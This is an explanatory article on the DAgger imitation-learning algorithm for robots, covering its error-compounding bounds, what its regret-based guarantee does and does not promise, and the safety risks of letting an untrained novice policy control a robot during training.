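# Safety during training in imitation learning: what DAgger guarantees and what it leaves open for robots

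## What is DAgger, and why does the learner take control before it is trained?

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) is a procedure, now widely used in robotics, for training a robot to copy an expert. The robot first learns from recordings of the expert at work. It then acts for itself while still poorly trained, and the expert supplies the right action for each situation it gets into. The robot trains again on all the data collected so far, and this cycle repeats. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011) and proved that, given enough rounds, it produces a controller that performs well. The proof does not establish how much harm the robot may do before then.

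### Learning to steer from a human driver

DAgger is a method of imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from examples of someone performing it. Imitation learning suits tasks that people can do but cannot easily write down as rules, and driving is one of its oldest applications. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, from around 1990, described ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. A person drove the van at about four miles an hour for about five minutes. Software shrank each camera image to 30 by 32 pixels, fed it to the network, and adjusted the network until its output matched the person's steering. The network then drove alone on dirt tracks, a cycle path and a two-lane highway, at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed.

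The person in this case is called the expert, though in other work the expert is often a program. A policy is a rule that maps what the robot observes to the action it takes. The network being trained is a policy called the novice. A rollout is one run of a policy, in the world or in a simulator. Theorists divide a rollout into T steps, with one decision at each, and call the robot's situation at a given step its state.

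The true cost of a driving task measures failures such as leaving the lane or hitting something. Recordings of a competent driver contain almost no information about this cost because such failures seldom occur. The learning program therefore minimises a surrogate loss, which measures disagreement between the novice and the expert. This loss might be the squared difference between their steering angles or the number of steps at which they choose different actions. It is an imperfect substitute because one degree of disagreement is harmless on a wide straight road but can be serious beside a ditch.

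Training only on recordings of the expert, with no rollouts by the novice, is called behavioural cloning. Pomerleau recognized early that a person who keeps to the middle of the road never shows the network how to get back there, although a network that drives by itself will eventually stray. He used software to generate the missing examples. From each camera image it made 14 more, showing the view with the van up to 1.25 metres to one side or turned by up to six degrees, and for each it calculated the steering that would bring the van back. This requires knowing exactly where the camera sits relative to flat ground and having a simple formula for the correction, neither of which is available for a robot arm that has just knocked over the cup it was reaching for.

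### How small errors compound

The problem Pomerleau noticed is called covariate shift, which means that the novice visits different states from the expert. In ordinary supervised learning, a wrong prediction doesn't affect the next input, but in driving, a steering error changes the next camera image. The new image resembles the training data less than the last one did, so a second error becomes more likely than the first.

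Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a number on the damage. Let each step of a task cost between 0 and 1, so that the worst possible run costs T. Write J(π) for the expected total cost of running policy π, and π⋆ for the expert. If the novice chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε, averaged over the states the *expert* visits, then

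J(π) ≤ J(π⋆) + T²ε.

One would have hoped for Tε, the number of errors that a classifier with error rate ε makes on T unrelated examples.

A car that adjusts its steering five times a second for twenty seconds and agrees with the human driver 99 per cent of the time has T = 100 and ε = 0.01. If errors had no after-effects, the car would make one mistake on average, for an expected extra cost of at most 1. The bound allows an extra cost of 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is the maximum of 1 at every step of the run. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) includes this maximum in the bound, giving the extra cost as at most min{H, εH²}, where H is the number of steps. Both terms equal 100 here, so 99 per cent agreement guarantees nothing.

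A single expected mistake can grow that far if, for example, the first wrong turn puts the car in a ditch and the novice, having no examples of ditches, stays there at a cost of 1 per step. With a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, the car spends an average of about 37 of the 100 steps in the ditch. The total can reach 100 because ε is an average over the whole run. A novice that always errs at the first step and matches the expert at the other 99 also has an error rate of 1 per cent, but it spends the entire run in the ditch. The bound is therefore tight, meaning that the extra cost does grow as T²ε in some problems. Ross and colleagues also quote a milder example, due to Kääriäinen, of a program that predicts a sequence and uses each prediction as the input for the next. Their formula for it gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps at the same error rate.

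All of this describes a worst case. In many tasks the learner can recover from errors. A car that drifts towards the edge of a lane, for example, may still recognise the road and steer back. Theoretical work in the past few years has revised the worst case both up and down. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic growth comes partly from how the clone is trained. They used the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. For a deterministic expert, and a single policy used at every step, the clone's shortfall relative to the expert then grows only linearly with the length of the task. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, methods that query the expert during training cannot do better. The result assumes that the set of candidate policies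 contains the expert, which is a strong assumption for a network that sees only camera images. Foster and colleagues think that interaction with the expert probably does help in practice, and that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain why.

The T²ε bound is less reassuring for robots, because their actions are usually continuous. The bound assumes that the novice matches the expert exactly at most steps. A novice can do that when choosing between "left" and "right", but a predicted steering angle is nearly always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that in this setting a smooth, deterministic clone's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor exponential in the number of steps, even in systems that damp out disturbances on their own. For such systems,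 remedies include policies that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking) and demonstrations that cover a broad enough spread of states. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) likewise derives error growth of order 2ᴴ for policies that use only the present state, and slower growth for chunked ones. But Simchowitz and colleagues also showed that when the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings of the expert can avoid exponential compounding in every case. This is the strongest theoretical reason for letting the novice act during training.

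### The algorithm

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) gives two reasons why having the expert demonstrate every possible situation would not fill the gap in the recordings: the set of possible camera images is far too large, and a policy of limited size may be unable to handle them all anyway. The learner needs to do well only in the states it will actually reach, so Ross and colleagues aim to minimise the surrogate loss averaged over d_π, the distribution of states that policy π visits. But d_π depends on how the car, the road and the policy interact, and nobody has a formula for that. The only way to sample from it is to run the policy and record where it goes. The learner therefore takes control before it is trained, because no one knows which mistakes the expert should correct until the learner has made them.

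Ross and Bagnell's 2010 work already contained a method on this principle. It trains a separate policy for each step, running the policies for the earlier steps and then turning the wheel over to the teacher. Errors stop compounding, but a drive of a thousand decisions needs a thousand policies, trained one after another. DAgger gets by with a single policy, which it retrains in every round:

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂₁ as the first novice.
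2. In round i, form the policy that will drive: πᵢ = βᵢπ⋆ + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ. The formula describes a biased coin tossed at each step. With probability βᵢ the expert's action goes to the robot, and otherwise the novice's does.
3. Run πᵢ for T steps, once or several times, and record every state it visits.
4. For each of those states s, obtain the expert's action π⋆(s) and store the pair (s, π⋆(s)).
5. Add the new pairs to D and keep all the old ones.
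6. Train the next novice, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on the whole of D by ordinary supervised learning.
7. After N rounds, return whichever novice does best on a validation test.

In the fourth line, as Bagnell describes it, the teacher provides a preferred steering angle, which the program records but does not execute. In a driving lesson with dual controls, the teacher could correct the car directly. If the novice drifts towards the right-hand edge, the expert's label is "left", but the car still follows the novice. It gets closer to the edge, and the expert labels that state too. The dataset therefore contains corrections for a sequence of worsening positions, none of which the expert would have reached alone. The fifth line keeps the next novice from forgetting how to drive on ordinary stretches of road as it learns to recover near the edges.

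The mixing probability β usually starts at 1, so the expert drives the whole first round and the second novice, trained on that round's data, is a behavioural clone. β then falls, commonly as βᵢ = pⁱ⁻¹ for some p below 1. With p = 0.5, the expert acts at half the steps in round two, a quarter in round three, and fewer than one in a hundred by round eight. With p = 0.9, it still acts at about 14 per cent of steps in round twenty. The theorem requires only that the average of β over all rounds tend to zero. In the simplest variant, β is 1 in the first round and 0 in every later one, and Ross and colleagues reported that this often works best.

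β was introduced to save data. The first novices make mistakes that take them to places later novices never visit, so labels collected there are largely wasted. The schedule is not a safety measure, because β depends on the round number and ignores where the robot is. Within a round, the novice is as likely to be given control at the edge of a drop as on an open road. Switching control between the expert and the novice also creates hazards of its own.

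### The experiments of 2011

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games that Ross and Bagnell had used the year before. In Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game, the task was to steer a kart moving at fixed speed around a track that floats in space, so the kart could fall off at any point. A human player supplied the correct joystick positions. The policy was a simple linear function of the colours in a 25-by-19-pixel image, and it updated the steering five times a second. Training ran for 20 rounds of one lap each, with about 1,000 data points per round, and the expert drove only in the first round.

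Behavioural cloning did not improve with more data because the expert's laps were nearly all alike, so later laps added little new information. Bagnell says the clone failed three or four times per lap. Neither overfitting nor the simplicity of the policy explains these failures, he says, because the clone predicted the player's steering about as well on unseen recordings as on its training data. SMILe is an earlier method that picks at random among the policies from successive rounds, and its policy still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. Cloning and DAgger used the same policy class, so the improvement must have come from the states in the training data.

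In Super Mario Bros. the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The novice chose which of four buttons to press five times a second, and its score was the distance Mario covered in stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units. The clone got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings never showed Mario standing right up against one. When the novice played during training, Mario ran into the same obstacles, but the novice received the planner's advice there and learned to get free.

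Ross and colleagues also used this game to compare schedules for β. Mario travelled a distance of 3,030 when the expert's share of control halved each round, and 2,980 when the expert played only in the first round. The difference is under 2 per cent, too small to support a firm conclusion, but Ross and colleagues offer an explanation for it. When the novice played alone, many of the early data points showed Mario stuck in one place. An occasional action from the expert freed him, and the rest of the run yielded more varied states. When the expert's share shrank by only a tenth each round (p = 0.9), learning was much slower, and performance was still rising when training stopped after 20 rounds.

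The same reasoning guides current work with far larger networks. In *DreamVLA*, Park, Rasyad and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to act on camera images and instructions in ordinary language. They argue that more clean demonstrations may not supply the corrections a robot needs once it has grasped slightly late or reached for a handle at a different angle, so they let the novice act and fail first. When it fails, the simulator restores a randomly chosen moment from the failed run and the expert carries on from there. Only successful recoveries enter the dataset, so not every state the novice visits is labelled. The gain from such rounds can be modest. In *VLX-Go*, by Lee, Ying and Zhao (2026), a person-following robot drove in simulation while a scripted controller labelled the states it visited, and success at following the right person among others rose from 55.8 to 58.2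 per cent.

In each of these experiments, the novice's failures had no lasting consequences. The policy that drove the kart in round two was cloned from a single lap. Such a policy typically falls off the track several times before the finish, but the game put the kart back at the centre of the track after every fall. Park and colleagues' simulator can reload the moment before a fall as often as training requires. Physical robots have no such function. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that real attempts use up time and equipment, often need human labour for resets, and may end in a failure that damages an object or leaves the robot unable to continue.

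## What does DAgger's theorem promise, and about which policy?

Ross and colleagues proved a theorem about the average loss of all the novices that DAgger produces. The best novice can't do worse than the average, so if the average is low, at least one novice must be good. The theorem doesn't cover how badly a single rollout can go, which anyone training a robot on a real road would want to know.

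### Regret and Follow-the-Leader

The proof borrows from online learning, a branch of learning theory that does without the usual assumption that all data come from one fixed source. Learning proceeds in rounds. In round i the learner commits to a policy π̂ᵢ, the environment reveals a loss function ℓᵢ, and the learner incurs the loss ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ). The next loss function may be quite different, and the theory even lets an adversary choose it. No learner can guarantee a low total under these conditions, because the adversary can pick losses that are high for every policy. Theorists therefore compare the learner with the best single policy chosen in hindsight. The difference is the learner's regret, and its average per round is

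γ_N = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) − min_π (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π).

An algorithm is no-regret if γ_N tends to zero as the number of rounds N grows. Despite the name, its total regret may grow without limit, as long as it grows more slowly than N.

DAgger fits this scheme if one treats all the rollouts of a round as a single example. The loss function for round i, ℓᵢ, is the surrogate loss averaged over the states that the policy in control visited in that round. Retraining on the whole dataset minimises ℓ₁ + … + ℓᵢ, so the next novice is the policy that would have done best over all the rounds so far, a rule called Follow-the-Leader. Each loss function depends on the policy that the learner has just chosen, which would invalidate many results in statistics, but the regret bound still applies because it holds even against an adversary who reacts to the learner.

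Follow-the-Leader is not always a no-regret algorithm. Suppose there are only two policies, A and B. B does slightly better in the first round, and from then on B fails in every even round and A in every odd one. Follow-the-Leader then always picks the policy that is about to fail, so it loses every round after the first. Keeping either policy throughout would have lost only about half of those rounds.

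Ross and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the surrogate loss is strongly convex. As a function of the policy's parameters, it must curve upwards everywhere at least as steeply as some fixed parabola. The learner can then settle on a compromise between A and B, and each new round shifts the compromise less than the one before. Cheng and Boots, in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, give a short derivation of the rate. Write α for the curvature of one round's loss and G for its greatest slope. After n rounds the summed loss has curvature nα, and the policy that was best for the first n − 1 rounds exceeds the new minimum by at most G²/(2αn). Total regret is at most the sum of these excesses, and 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N is at most ln N + 1. Hence

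γ_N ≤ (G²/2α) × (ln N + 1)/N.

Ridge regression, which Ross and colleagues used to steer the kart, meets the assumption, but neural networks generally do not. Cheng and Boots note that methods in this family have still worked well where nobody could verify the assumption.

### From the average to the best policy

Suppose first that the novice acts alone in every round, so that β = 0. The data from round i then come from exactly the states that π̂ᵢ visits, and ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) is that novice's loss on its own states. Write L(π̂ᵢ) for this loss, and ε_N for the average loss of the best policy in hindsight. The smallest of N numbers is at most their average, and by the definition of regret the average has two parts:

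minᵢ L(π̂ᵢ) ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ L(π̂ᵢ) = ε_N + γ_N.

If the expert shares control, the novice alone would have visited somewhat different states. With probability (1 − βᵢ)ᵀ the coin never picks the expert during a rollout of T steps, and the states are the novice's own. In the remaining cases they may be entirely different. Ross and colleagues allow for this with a penalty, in which ℓ_max is the largest possible loss at one step:

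minᵢ L(π̂ᵢ) ≤ ε_N + γ_N + (2ℓ_max/N) Σᵢ min(1, Tβᵢ).

For T = 500 and an expert's share that halves each round, the sum is about 11 and the penalty is about 22/N per step. If the expert drives only the first round, the penalty is 2/N. If the expert never drives, there is no penalty, and for this reason *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2018) leaves the mixing out of its analysis. Giving the expert more of the driving only loosens the bound, though it would presumably make the early rollouts safer.

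### From disagreement to cost

So far the bound concerns disagreement with the expert. To bound the true cost of the task, we also need to know how much a single disagreement can add to it. The recoverability constant u is the most that the total cost can increase when the novice takes any one wrong action, in any state it may reach, and the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

Now imagine runs in which the novice acts for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. At t = 0 the whole run is the expert's, and at t = T it is the novice's. Raising t by one gives the novice one more step, with the expert still to follow. This adds cost only if the novice disagrees with the expert at that step, and then at most u. Summing over all T steps gives

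J(π̂) ≤ J(π⋆) + uTε,

where ε is the novice's average loss on its own states. (The surrogate loss must be at least 1 whenever the two disagree.) For the best of DAgger's novices, after enough rounds, the bound becomes J(π⋆) + uTε_N + O(1), where O(1) stands for a constant that does not grow with T.

If a car drifts out of its lane at a cost of 1 per step and the expert needs three steps to bring it back, u is 3. With T = 500 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost is at most 15. But if a wrong action can put the car in a ditch that even the expert cannot leave, every remaining step costs 1 and u comes close to T. The bound on the extra cost then rises to about 500 × 500 × 0.01 = 2,500, which is five times the highest cost a run can have and matches the T²ε bound for behavioural cloning. Because u is a maximum, one such ditch within the novice's reach is enough to make the bound this loose, even if the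 expert can recover quickly everywhere else. Damage that lasts beyond the end of the run is not included in u. The theory assigns a cost of at most 1 per step and assumes the next rollout starts afresh, so a wrecked car adds at most T, however expensive the repair.

Robots with continuous actions need a slightly different definition, since they almost never match the expert exactly. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, require that the extra cost of an action be at most u times its distance from the expert's action. A steering angle half a degree off then adds little cost, provided that the cost changes smoothly with the angle.

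DAgger does not train on the task's cost. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, illustrate the danger with a road along a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert's advice is to go straight on, which is very easy to imitate. A novice that drives off the cliff at once may therefore have a low surrogate loss, and DAgger may choose that policy. Ross and Bagnell propose AggreVaTe, which does train on cost. The novice drives up to a random moment and tries an action, then the expert takes over and the program records the cost of the rest of the run. The novice therefore has to take a bad action for the program to learn its cost. Ross and Bagnell accept this because, in their words, "we care only about the final learned policy".

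### What the bound requires of the policy class

The term ε_N does not shrink with more rounds. If ε_N is 0.01 and T is 500, the bound still allows five mistakes per rollout after any amount of training. ε_N is zero when the class of candidate policies contains a deterministic expert. Otherwise, it is small only if some policy in the class does well on average across all the states the novices visited.

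Lee and colleagues consider this a very strict requirement, because the best policy in hindsight must do well even in states that only the poor early novices reached. Yet the theorem matters most when the requirement is hard to meet. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue that if the policy class contains the expert, behavioural cloning with enough data will also find it. They consider interaction with the expert necessary when the class cannot represent the expert and the recordings miss some of the states that the learner will reach. For problems between these two cases, where the expert visits every state at least occasionally, they propose correcting for covariate shift with a simulator and the existing recordings.

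### In what sense is the guarantee asymptotic?

DAgger's guarantee is an inequality with every term written out, and it holds for every number of rounds N, not only in the limit of infinitely many. It is therefore not strictly asymptotic, although writers sometimes call it that. But the terms besides ε_N are large at first, so the bound becomes informative only when N is large.

Ross and colleagues state that, with unlimited data in each round, the number of rounds must grow in proportion to T, up to logarithmic factors, for the excess loss to fall to order 1/T per step, or a constant number of mistakes per rollout. With only a few rollouts in each round, chance adds another term, and a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ needs on the order of T² log(1/δ) rounds. For the bound on true cost, these figures become uT and u²T² log(1/δ). At T = 500 and δ = 0.05, reducing the chance term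 to one mistake per rollout takes about 1.5 million rollouts, or nearly five years of continuous driving at five decisions per second. Ross and colleagues suggest that a finer analysis might replace T² with T.

The bound is large even without the chance term. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, each unit of loss counts as one mistake, the novice drives alone, and G²/2α = 1. Average regret is then at most (ln N + 1)/N per step. The table shows how many more mistakes than the best policy in hindsight this bound allows for T = 500, with one rollout per round and five decisions per second.

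| Rounds (N) | Driving time | Excess mistakes allowed per rollout, on average | Excess mistakes allowed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 seconds | 500 | 500 |
| 20 | 33 minutes | 100 | about 2,000 |
| 100 | 2.8 hours | 28 | about 2,800 |
| 500 | 14 hours | 7 | about 3,600 |
| 4,750 | 5.5 days | just under 1 | about 4,730 |

After 20 rounds, the bound still allows the best novice to err at a fifth of all steps. In the kart game, 15 rounds were enough to produce a policy that never fell off the track. A lap took about 1,000 decisions, so the same formula allows about 250 excess mistakes per lap after 15 rounds. Falls and mistakes are different, but the bound is clearly very loose here. Setting G²/2α to 1 was also optimistic. The kart's regression had a penalty weight of 0.001, and if the penalty were the only source of curvature, the constant would be 500G².

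The theorem guarantees only the figures in the table. Loose bounds are normal in learning theory, and practitioners rightly expect DAgger to do much better, but they base that expectation on experiments with particular tracks and policies.

### What the bound allows during training

Because the proof bounds an average, it also bounds the total number of mistakes the novices make during training, which is at most NTε_N + T(ln N + 1) over the first N rollouts. So, for instance, a robot cannot keep failing at the same rate indefinitely if some policy in its class would have done well on the states it met.

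The constraint is weakest at the start. Over the first 20 rollouts, it allows about 2,000 excess mistakes in 10,000 steps, more than two fifths of all the excess it allows over 4,750 rollouts. It also hardly restricts how those mistakes are spread, so four of the 20 rollouts could consist entirely of mistakes.

The average also obscures early disasters if later rounds go well. Suppose that in the second round the car leaves the road at once and all 500 of its decisions are wrong. Over 4,750 rounds, this raises the average by about 0.1 mistakes per rollout. A crash can also involve few mistakes. A novice that agrees with the expert for 499 steps and then turns into a wall has made only one, fewer than a novice that wobbles harmlessly down the middle of the lane.

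Multiplying the total by u converts it into cost. With u = 3, the excess cost of the first 20 rollouts is at most 6,000, out of a possible 10,000. If errors are irreversible and u is close to 500, the limit is about a million, a hundred times the maximum possible cost of those rollouts. The bound therefore puts no useful limit on harm during training for tasks in which harm is permanent. Methods that do limit the total harm of learning need other assumptions.

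### The last policy

The theorem's guarantee applies to the best novice in the sequence, which still has to be identified. Cheng and Boots note that this requires either gathering enough data in every round to compare the novices reliably or storing them all for a final test on another large dataset. On a physical robot, such a test means more rollouts by policies of unknown quality. The guarantee also holds, on average, for a policy picked at random from the sequence and kept for a whole run. Picking at random avoids the test, but the poorly performing novice from round one is as likely to be chosen as any other.

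People often deploy the last novice because it has trained on the most data. Ross and Bagnell extended their guarantee to the last policy only where the distribution of visited states converges over the rounds. Cheng and Boots showed that it need not converge. They define a stability constant θ by dividing a measure of how strongly a change of policy alters the next training problem, because the new policy visits different states, by the curvature α. If θ is below 1, the novices converge and the last one's excess loss shrinks as N^(2(θ−1)). For θ = 0.5 this is 1/N, but for θ = 0.9 the number of rounds must grow 32-fold to halve the excess. If θ is above 1, the last policy may get worse without limit.

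Their example of such a failure has two steps, and a policy is a single number x that serves as the action at both. The first action has zero cost and moves the system from position 0 to position θx, with θ = 10. The cost of the second action is the square of its distance from the current position. The expert always chooses an action equal to the current position, so at 10x it would choose 10x. The novice chooses x, which gives a cost of (10x − x)² = 81x². The policy x = 0 is perfect because the system stays at 0 and the cost is zero.

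Suppose the first novice is x = 1. It reaches position 10, where the expert's label is 10, so the second novice is 10. That novice reaches 100, where the label is 100. The third novice is the number that best fits both labels, their mean of 55. It reaches 550, and the fourth novice is the mean of 10, 100 and 550, which is 220. The costs of these four policies are 81, 8,100, about 245,000 and about 3.9 million. Cheng and Boots chose a starting value other than 0 to imitate limited numerical precision. Even a first novice of one millionth would lead to values above 1 by round 16.

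These training rounds follow AggreVaTe, which ignores the first step because it adds no loss. DAgger would also count disagreement at the first step, where the expert's action is 0, and the sequence would then be 1, 5, 15, 35, which still rises but more slowly. A cap on x, like the limit on any motor, would not help, because the novices would climb to the cap and stay there.

None of this contradicts the theorem. The best policy in the sequence is the first one, which is the policy AggreVaTe would return. The term ε_N is also very large. The labels from the four rounds are 10, 100, 550 and 2,200, and the single number that fits them best, 715, has an average squared error of about 777,000. The theorem therefore guarantees a policy whose loss is at most about 777,000 plus regret, and the first novice is well within that bound. The perfect policy fits the four labels even less well than 715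 does, because it is perfect only at position 0, where none of the novices stayed.

Cheng and Boots offer two ways to stabilise training. One is to let the expert act at a fixed share q of the steps, but with θ = 1.1 and 500 steps, q must exceed 99.5 per cent, and the final bound then also includes a constant error. The other is to give extra weight to the expert's demonstrations, so that the novice stays close to them. The extra weight must exceed θ − 1, which is 9 in the example and only 0.1 when θ is 1.1.

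Lee and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with a car that meets many easy stretches of road and a few dangerous ones. Low regret means that the car does well on average, so it can follow lanes well and still be very poor at avoiding collisions. They propose measuring dynamic regret, which compares each novice with the best policy for the states of its own round. They prove that dynamic regret tends to zero under a condition like θ < 1, and their algorithm adjusts the regularisation during training to meet this condition. In *Continuous Online Learning and New Insights to Online Imitation Learning*, Lee, Cheng and colleagues (2019) later showed that achieving low dynamic regret is equivalent to solving certain equilibrium problems, where the solution is a policy that is the best response to the states it produces. A policy that leaves the car at the bottom of a cliff can also be a solution,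 if the expert's advice there is easy to follow.

### Newer bounds

Theorists have since replaced regret on convex losses with other assumptions. For a finite class Π that contains a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues give DAgger's shortfall after n rollouts as order uT log|Π|/n. To prove that querying the expert brings no general improvement, they use a system with two states, two actions and u = 1, in which any method can fall short by order T/n. So the need for more rollouts as T grows is not just an artefact of the 2011 proof.

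Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count the expert's labels instead of whole rollouts. Their variant of DAgger asks for one label per round, at a randomly chosen state of the novice's run, and its shortfall after N labels is at most uT(log|Π| + 2 log(1/δ))/N. This bound is lower than the best one for behavioural cloning when the novice can recover from a mistake with little loss. In simulated walking and running tasks, the method often matched cloning with half the labels. It saves the expert's time but requires the novice to drive more. For a million candidate policies, u = 3, T = 500 and δ = 0.05, the bound falls to 1 after about 30,000 labels, each from a separate rollout.

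*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the case for interaction. It considers an expert who sometimes errs and a learner meant to match what the expert would do without errors. Once the expert errs more than about once per run, the number of recordings needed to learn from recordings alone grows exponentially with T. If the learner can query the expert in the states it visits itself, the number of rounds needed grows only as T². The experiments cover arithmetic and mathematical reasoning by language models, but human drivers also make errors.

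*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the requirement that the learner's policy class fit the expert. Its algorithm needs only to represent the expert's value function, which gives the expected return of taking an action and then following the expert. In simulated control tasks, it did better than DAgger, most clearly when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. Its guarantee requires on the order of T⁵ queries, with the same bound on interaction with the environment, so in the worst case training would take far too long for any robot. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) leaves open whether learners that must imitate the expert's policy directly can use interaction to avoid an error penalty that grows with the length of the task.

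Guarantees based on low regret also have limits. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that small online regret alone does not imply the paper's guarantee, which uses a measure that heavily penalises a student for actions the teacher would almost never take. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) derives its guarantee from an average over training iterations, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n, so the guarantee can hold despite a few very bad iterations, as DAgger's can.

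All these results concern how well a policy performs after training, or how much data it takes to reach that performance. In *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang distinguish this aim from safety while the novice is still learning, which is the focus of methods that let the expert take control during a rollout.

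## What can go wrong while the novice is in control?

DAgger already lets the expert take control during a rollout, but only at randomly chosen steps. If the mixing probability β is 0.85, the novice acts at about 15 of every 100 steps. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) point out in *DropoutDAgger* that the robot therefore executes even a highly unsafe novice action with probability 1 − β.

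Suppose a car drives beside a ditch for ten steps, and any wrong action would put it in the ditch. With β = 0.85, the chance that the novice acts at least once in those steps is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent would require a β of about 0.999.

A single step of bad steering often does little harm, because the expert will probably act at the next one. Longer spells of novice control are more dangerous, and they become common as β falls. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) trained policies to weave a car between stationary vehicles. Its DAgger runs set β to 0.85 in the first round and multiplied it by 0.85 after each round, so the novice's share of the steps rose from 15 per cent in round one to 56 per cent in round five. If each drive lasts 500 steps at five decisions per second, the novice steers for an unbroken second or more about once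 in 30 drives in round one, and about 12 times per drive in round five.

Menda and colleagues measured in simulation how choosing at random between the expert and the novice affects reward during training. They trained a running robot whose reward was the distance it covered. They started β, the probability that the expert acts, at 1 and multiplied it by 0.63 each round. During training, the expert and novice together earned less reward than the expert did alone, and the loss was larger when the novice received noisy observations. Reward is an indirect measure of safety, though, since a robot that runs more slowly is not necessarily damaged.

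### States that nobody has demonstrated

The first novices have the least data and make the most mistakes, so they soon reach states that the expert's recordings do not cover. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) describes this happening on a real drone. The 420-gram drone flew forwards at a fixed speed while the novice used the camera image to steer it left or right. The human pilot had avoided trees early, so most of the recordings showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The novice flew much closer to trees than the pilot ever had, and the data contained no examples of the hard turn it then needed.

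In an indoor test among artificial trees, the controllers from the first two rounds each failed to avoid an obstacle. After the third round, the drone avoided every obstacle in all 11 training layouts. Outdoors, the first novice sometimes failed to avoid large trees in plain view in the middle of the image. In dense forest, the drone failed to avoid trees more often after the second round than after the first. The researchers kept the drone on a light tether, and the pilot could take over or force an emergency landing.

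A better starting policy reduces this risk. Kelly and colleagues trained their first novice on 10,000 of the expert's actions before letting it drive.

Poor early novices can also spoil the learning permanently. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) compared two ways of gathering data. In human-centric sampling, the expert controls the robot, as in behavioural cloning. In robot-centric sampling, the novice controls the robot and the expert labels the states it visits, as in DAgger with β = 0. Laskey and colleagues proved that in some problems human-centric sampling finds the best policy while robot-centric sampling may never find it.

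Their example has three decisions in a row and only two policies, "always left" and "always right". The expert starts by choosing left. This succeeds three times in four, and the expert then chooses left twice more. Otherwise the robot slips to the right-hand side, where the expert chooses right for the remaining two decisions. "Always left" is the better policy, with an average of half a mistake per run compared with one for "always right". But a single initial demonstration has a 1 in 4 chance of containing a slip. The labels are then left, right, right, so the majority favours "always right". That policy goes to the right-hand side and collects the same three labels on every run, so the majority never changes. With four initial demonstrations, the chance of this falls to 1 in 256.

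### When the right label comes too late

Even a perfect expert cannot rescue the robot from some states. *Inevitable collision states* defines these as states from which the robot eventually hits an obstacle whatever it does next. In *The region of inevitable collision* (2020), LaValle gives the example of a vehicle two metres from a large wall and travelling towards it at 100 km/h.

The region in which it is too late to brake grows quickly with speed. A vehicle moving at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, where a is its maximum braking rate. A car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 12 metres at 50 km/h and 48 metres at 100 km/h. If it makes five decisions per second, it travels 5.6 metres between decisions at the higher speed, so a single wrong action can carry it past the last point at which braking would have worked. The slow forest drone had far more room for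 error, since at 1.5 metres per second and an assumed braking rate of 2 metres per second squared, a drone can stop in about 0.6 metres.

These distances assume that the expert responds instantly and has full control. At 100 km/h, a one-second reaction time adds 28 metres. Mixing control lengthens the distance further, because only some of the expert's braking commands reach the car. In round five of Kelly and colleagues' schedule, the expert is in control at about 44 per cent of the steps (β ≈ 0.44). If the novice coasts at the other steps, the car needs about 109 metres to stop on average, instead of 48.

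DAgger would still record the expert's label, "brake", at every step of the approach. The labels from before the crash became unavoidable can teach a later novice to avoid the wall, but they cannot help the current one. A supervisor will usually step in before a crash, as the drone's pilot did, so the most dangerous states go unlabelled. The researchers argued that DAgger's guarantee still holds when the pilot intervenes, as long as the robot can learn a policy that stays within the region where the pilot does not need to.

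The laws of motion imply that inevitable-collision states exist, but finding their boundary is much harder. The boundary depends on the obstacles and on what the robot can do, and LaValle wrote that there was no practical way to determine accurately whether a state lies inside it. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) places the boundary where a "safety value function" changes sign, but that function holds only for specified dynamics, obstacle shapes and disturbances. An ordinary collision detector is not enough because, as Kelly and colleagues note, a car may be in free space and still be certain to crash.

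### Switching between two stable controllers

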